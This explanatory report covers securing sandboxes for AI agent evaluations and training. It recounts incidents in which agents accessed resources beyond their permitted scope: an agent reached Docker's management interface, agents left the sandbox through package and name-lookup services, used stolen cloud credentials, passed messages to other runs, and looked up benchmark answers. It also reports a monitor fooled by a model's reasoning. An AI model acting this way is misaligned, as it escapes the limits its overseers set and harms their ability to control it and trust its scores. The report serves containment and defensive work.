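o1-preview could start its own container because Docker's management interface accepted requests from the agent's network. An operator can prevent this by putting the interface on a separate network that only the harness and the administrators can reach, or by taking it off the network so that only programs on the host can call it. Requiring a certificate as well is sensible, but it shouldn't be the only protection, because agents are good at finding misplaced credentials.

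This is somewhat less convenient, because the harness has to run outside the agent's container and handle every start and restart itself. If an agent needs to build containers as part of its work, an operator can give it its own Docker daemon inside a disposable virtual machine that contains nothing else, so the agent gains very little by taking control of the daemon.

Containers are a fairly weak barrier even when an agent can't reach the interface, because they share the host's operating system kernel. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that capable models can find and exploit known container weaknesses deliberately planted in the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark.

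In a talk on 1 July 2026, reported by the technology news site The Stack, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for *microVMs*, small virtual machines that each have their own operating system kernel. An agent that takes over its microVM still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Running programs directly on the host is faster, but Bhardwaj thought security should come before performance. OpenAI evidently hadn't used microVMs everywhere, since it began requiring them throughout the affected research environment only on 20 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion.

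### Closing indirect routes to the internet

Blocking all egress and then allowing particular destinations is safer than allowing everything and blocking the dangerous destinations, because nobody can list every dangerous route in advance. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, collected from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. Those lists covered commands rather than network traffic, but a list of forbidden destinations has the same weakness.

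OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in the July tests, but they got out through the package server, which did. To find such routes, an operator can list every service the agent can reach, add everything those services can reach, and repeat until the list stops growing. Suppose an agent can use a package server and a name-lookup service. If the package server downloads missing packages from public registries, the list includes the internet. If the lookup service forwards unfamiliar names to public servers, it gives the agent a second route to the internet, even if the agent's own firewall blocks every outside address.

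Someone has to repeat this exercise whenever a service changes. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so a correct list may be wrong two months later.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents a package proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He would have agents request packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't made outbound traffic impossible. He said high-security tests normally use a *data diode*, hardware that lets data through in only one direction.

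Keirstead's design suits security tests, where the operator can usually predict which packages an agent will need. It is harder to use in training, where thousands of agents may request packages that nobody expected. An automatic supplier could handle these requests, but it would be another indirect route to the internet, because it would take requests from agents and have internet access itself. If it accepted only a package name and version from a fixed list, it would still be a much narrower route than a full package server.

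OpenAI later removed the package server from the affected environment, so at least some of its research did not need one. But containment does slow research down. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI kept strict controls in place after the intrusion "to the detriment of research velocity".

### Giving each run its own space

On the package server, agents in separate runs could read what the others had written. Giving each run its own credential might not have prevented this. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents still left messages in folder names, and the rebuilt server issued year-long access tokens to anonymous callers.

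Many runs can usually read from the same store safely if none of them can write to it. Sharing also saves storage, since separate copies of 5 gigabytes of packages for 30,000 agents would take up 150,000 gigabytes. Anything an agent writes can go into a private space that the harness deletes after the run. That deletion would have removed the key material that a later group of agents found on OpenAI's server.

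An operator can test whether runs are separated by writing a random string in one run and searching for it from another. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend a similar check using a *canary token*, a hidden random value that an agent solving the task honestly has no reason to see. If an agent reproduces the token, it has reached something it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted.

Private spaces make some legitimate work harder. Agents can't reuse results from earlier runs, and engineers investigating a failure have to copy out any files they need. Agents that are supposed to cooperate also need an approved channel, which the operator can log and limit to the agents on that task.

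### Limits that the agent cannot change

On 9 July, an OpenAI agent had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox but still couldn't connect directly to the internet, because OpenAI's outbound controls were outside that machine. The agent could have disabled a firewall inside it.

On 19 July, agents that had obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems used them to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. The load balancers may have exposed part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of such entry points. More generally, the credentials for changing network rules belong in a separate account that no workload can reach. Engineers will then sometimes have to wait for another team to open a connection they need.

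Operators also need more than one layer of protection, and the layers should not fail for the same reason. Suppose two network filters are each misconfigured in 2% of environments. If the mistakes are unrelated, both filters will be wrong in 0.04% of environments. But if half of each filter's mistakes come from a template they share, both will be wrong in about 1% of environments, 25 times as often.

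Monitors can have a similar problem if they rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the record of Mythos 5 publishing a harmful package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. With Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, at roughly twice the cost.

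### Checking the task

Before the agent receives its first prompt, the harness should connect to the target from the agent's container and confirm that the expected service responds. If it doesn't, the harness can restart the target or cancel the run. It should record a cancelled run as void, because counting it as a failure would understate the model's ability.

The harness also needs to repeat this check during the run. Anthropic's internal model lost its target at a 24-hour limit, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. An agent in a hacking exercise may also crash the target with a legitimate attack. The harness should then restart the target, tell the agent, and cancel the run only if the restart fails.

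A running target can still be impossible to break into. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. The most direct way to confirm this is to run a known working solution in the same environment. Broken tasks are common enough to justify the effort. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings.

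Nobody has a solution to run for the hardest tasks. OpenAI could delete the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, but the next model might solve some of them, and the test would then miss an important increase in ability. A better option is to keep them in a separate group and run them only in the strictest sandbox, with someone watching.

The prompt should state the scope truthfully. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the second sentence becomes false, and the agent may conclude that a real website is simulated. An agent given the first sentence still knows not to use a connection it discovers.

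A truthful statement of scope can quickly become less effective. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope usually stopped Mythos 5, but it worked in only 55% of cases once the model had taken one more turn. The harness could repeat the reminder regularly, though Anthropic doesn't report testing whether repeated reminders keep working.

The agent also needs a way to report a fault and end the run. Operators should test this option beforehand, since an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop and couldn't. Some agents will use it to avoid difficult tasks. The harness can discourage this by checking the target whenever an agent reports a fault. If the target works, the harness sends the agent that result and lets it continue.

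### Testing from inside the sandbox

A test run from outside the sandbox can miss routes that are open to the agent. For example, a firewall may block access to a Docker management interface from everywhere except the containers on its own host. Immediately before each run, the harness should therefore test the agent's own tools to confirm that they cannot reach the management interface. It should also confirm that they cannot reach an external address that the operator controls, either directly or through any permitted service.

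Even a simple version of this test would have found the open connection in Irregular's environments. At ten seconds per run, testing the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would have taken about 390 hours of machine time. Ten seconds is very little compared with the individual runs in the incidents, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

A fixed test finds only the routes its designer thought of, so Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester tells the model to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI is developing similar tests with its own models.

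### The o1-preview set-up, check by check

The table applies these checks to the Docker episode, roughly in the order they would take effect. Each row assumes that all earlier checks were missing or had failed.

| Check | What would have happened | Would it have stopped the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a known solution when selecting the challenge | It would probably have worked, since the fault may have appeared only later | Probably not |
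| Test connectivity from inside | The management interface responds and the harness cancels the run | Yes, before the first command |
| Confirm that the target is running | The target doesn't respond and the harness cancels the run | Yes, before the first command |
| State that only the target is in scope | The model has a reason to leave the interface alone | Perhaps, after the scan |
| Offer a way to report a fault | The model can report the failed connection | Perhaps, before or after the scan |
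| Put the interface on another network | The scan finds no interface | Yes, at the scan |
| Require a certificate | The interface refuses to list the containers | Yes, after the scan, unless the model finds a certificate |
| Deny egress | Nothing changes, because every step took place on one host | No |
| Give each run its own host | The model can affect only its own run | No, but it limits the damage |
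| Grade the method | The printed flag earns nothing | No, but it corrects the score |

Either of the two checks that cancel the run would have been enough, but operators should use both. If OpenAI had checked only the target, a later agent with a working but difficult target could still have found the interface. Closing only the interface would have left the model with an impossible task and up to 60 rounds of tool use to look for another route.

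Blocking outbound network traffic would have made no difference here, because a sandbox with no internet access can still let an agent control the host machine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident lists many measures under "Changes made", but its wording shows that several were unfinished. The table shows the status in late August 2026, according to the two companies.

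| Company | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remove the package server from the affected research environment | Done |
| OpenAI | Run all work in that environment in microVMs | Done |
| OpenAI | Prevent workloads from creating public entry points | Done |
| OpenAI | Restrict outbound traffic to approved destinations, with two separate layers of network isolation | In progress |
| OpenAI | Monitor the reasoning of every model that has tools | In progress |
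| OpenAI | Stop an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond to an alert | Planned |
| Anthropic | Block outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default | Done, mostly before July |
| Anthropic | Block escape attempts in evaluations as they happen, end the task and alert a person | Done |
| Anthropic | Move high-risk internal security tests to stronger isolation | Done |
| Anthropic | Resume outside security tests under new rules on isolation, scope and monitoring | Done |
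| Anthropic | Fix the sandbox misconfigurations found in its internal review | In progress |
| Anthropic | Review the high-risk training environments that remain paused | In progress |

In that internal review, Anthropic found no case where a model broke through its own sandbox software to reach outside resources. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This suggests that such misconfigurations are fairly common and that most do no visible harm, which is probably why they last.

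### The filter incident of 20 September

Less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in training got past a network filter. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web to find information about the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it guessed which benchmark the question came from, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked for the answer there.

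The agent still had an unanswered question, so it began testing its network access. OpenAI's web proxy blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the environment's name-lookup service could still reach the internet, so the agent used it to send the chatbot questions. This looks like a misconfiguration, since the lookup service was working normally and the filter allowed more than OpenAI intended.

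The agent could reach the lookup service, which could reach the internet. Tracing indirect routes would have exposed this path, but a connectivity test that tried only ordinary web requests would have missed it. OpenAI had no second barrier to stop this traffic. The company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

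Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Under the August plan, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied here, they were about two hours late. An unreliable automatic stop may be worse than none if staff assume nothing is wrong when it hasn't triggered. Operators should regularly test the whole sequence by triggering a harmless alert and confirming that the run ends.

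The Israeli news site Srugim reports in *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* that OpenAI has since limited name lookups to an approved list and added blocks at two separate layers, either of which should have prevented the bypass. These changes apply two of the principles in its August plan. OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm the repair and do further security testing.

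OpenAI also stopped training the model involved, although it said the run's reward already penalised what the agent did. A penalty makes an agent less likely to try a route again, but it can't prevent the first attempt, so better grading doesn't remove the need for a secure sandbox.

### Realism against containment

Real attackers download tools, read documentation and rent servers. A test that forbids all this may underestimate what a model could do, which is why AISI gave its agents internet access in July. In its first post on its own incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of such access against its risks.

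Operators can recover much of the realism by installing common tools and saving relevant documentation in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks with new ones based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. An operator could copy these into a sealed environment to keep the test current without a connection. A sealed test can't measure how well an agent uses live services, so a few tests will still need a connection. Anthropic now permits this for its unreleased models only after working with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. After September, it seems reasonable to demand a demonstration that they can halt such a run.

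Another drawback of sealed environments is that a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic built a simulation in which the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every severely harmful run, the model appeared to believe that at least part of the situation was fake, so it is hard to know how often the same models would attack something they believed was real.

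Whether the model believes the sandbox is real matters less when the tester wants to know what it can do, since an attack that works on an imitation server shows skill either way. Sandboxes for those tests can usually stay sealed. To learn how a model behaves when it gets stuck, developers will probably have to rely more on records of ordinary work, where the agent has narrow permissions and a monitor is running.

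Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out of the container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because some targets are among the most secure software. But a sandbox doesn't need better software than its target if it gives the agent less to attack. An operator can do this by leaving out the network connection, storing the answers on another machine and removing every service the task doesn't need.

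Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose measuring security by cost. A tester might pay for $10,000 worth of attempts to break the environment and consider it effectively secure if they all fail. The budget has to reflect the size of the real evaluation. If a run costs $50, an evaluation with 1,000 runs gives agents $50,000 worth of attempts, five times what the tester paid for. Agents may also pool their discoveries, as those on OpenAI's message board did. The result applies only to the model that made the attempts, so the tester has to repeat the exercise for each new one.
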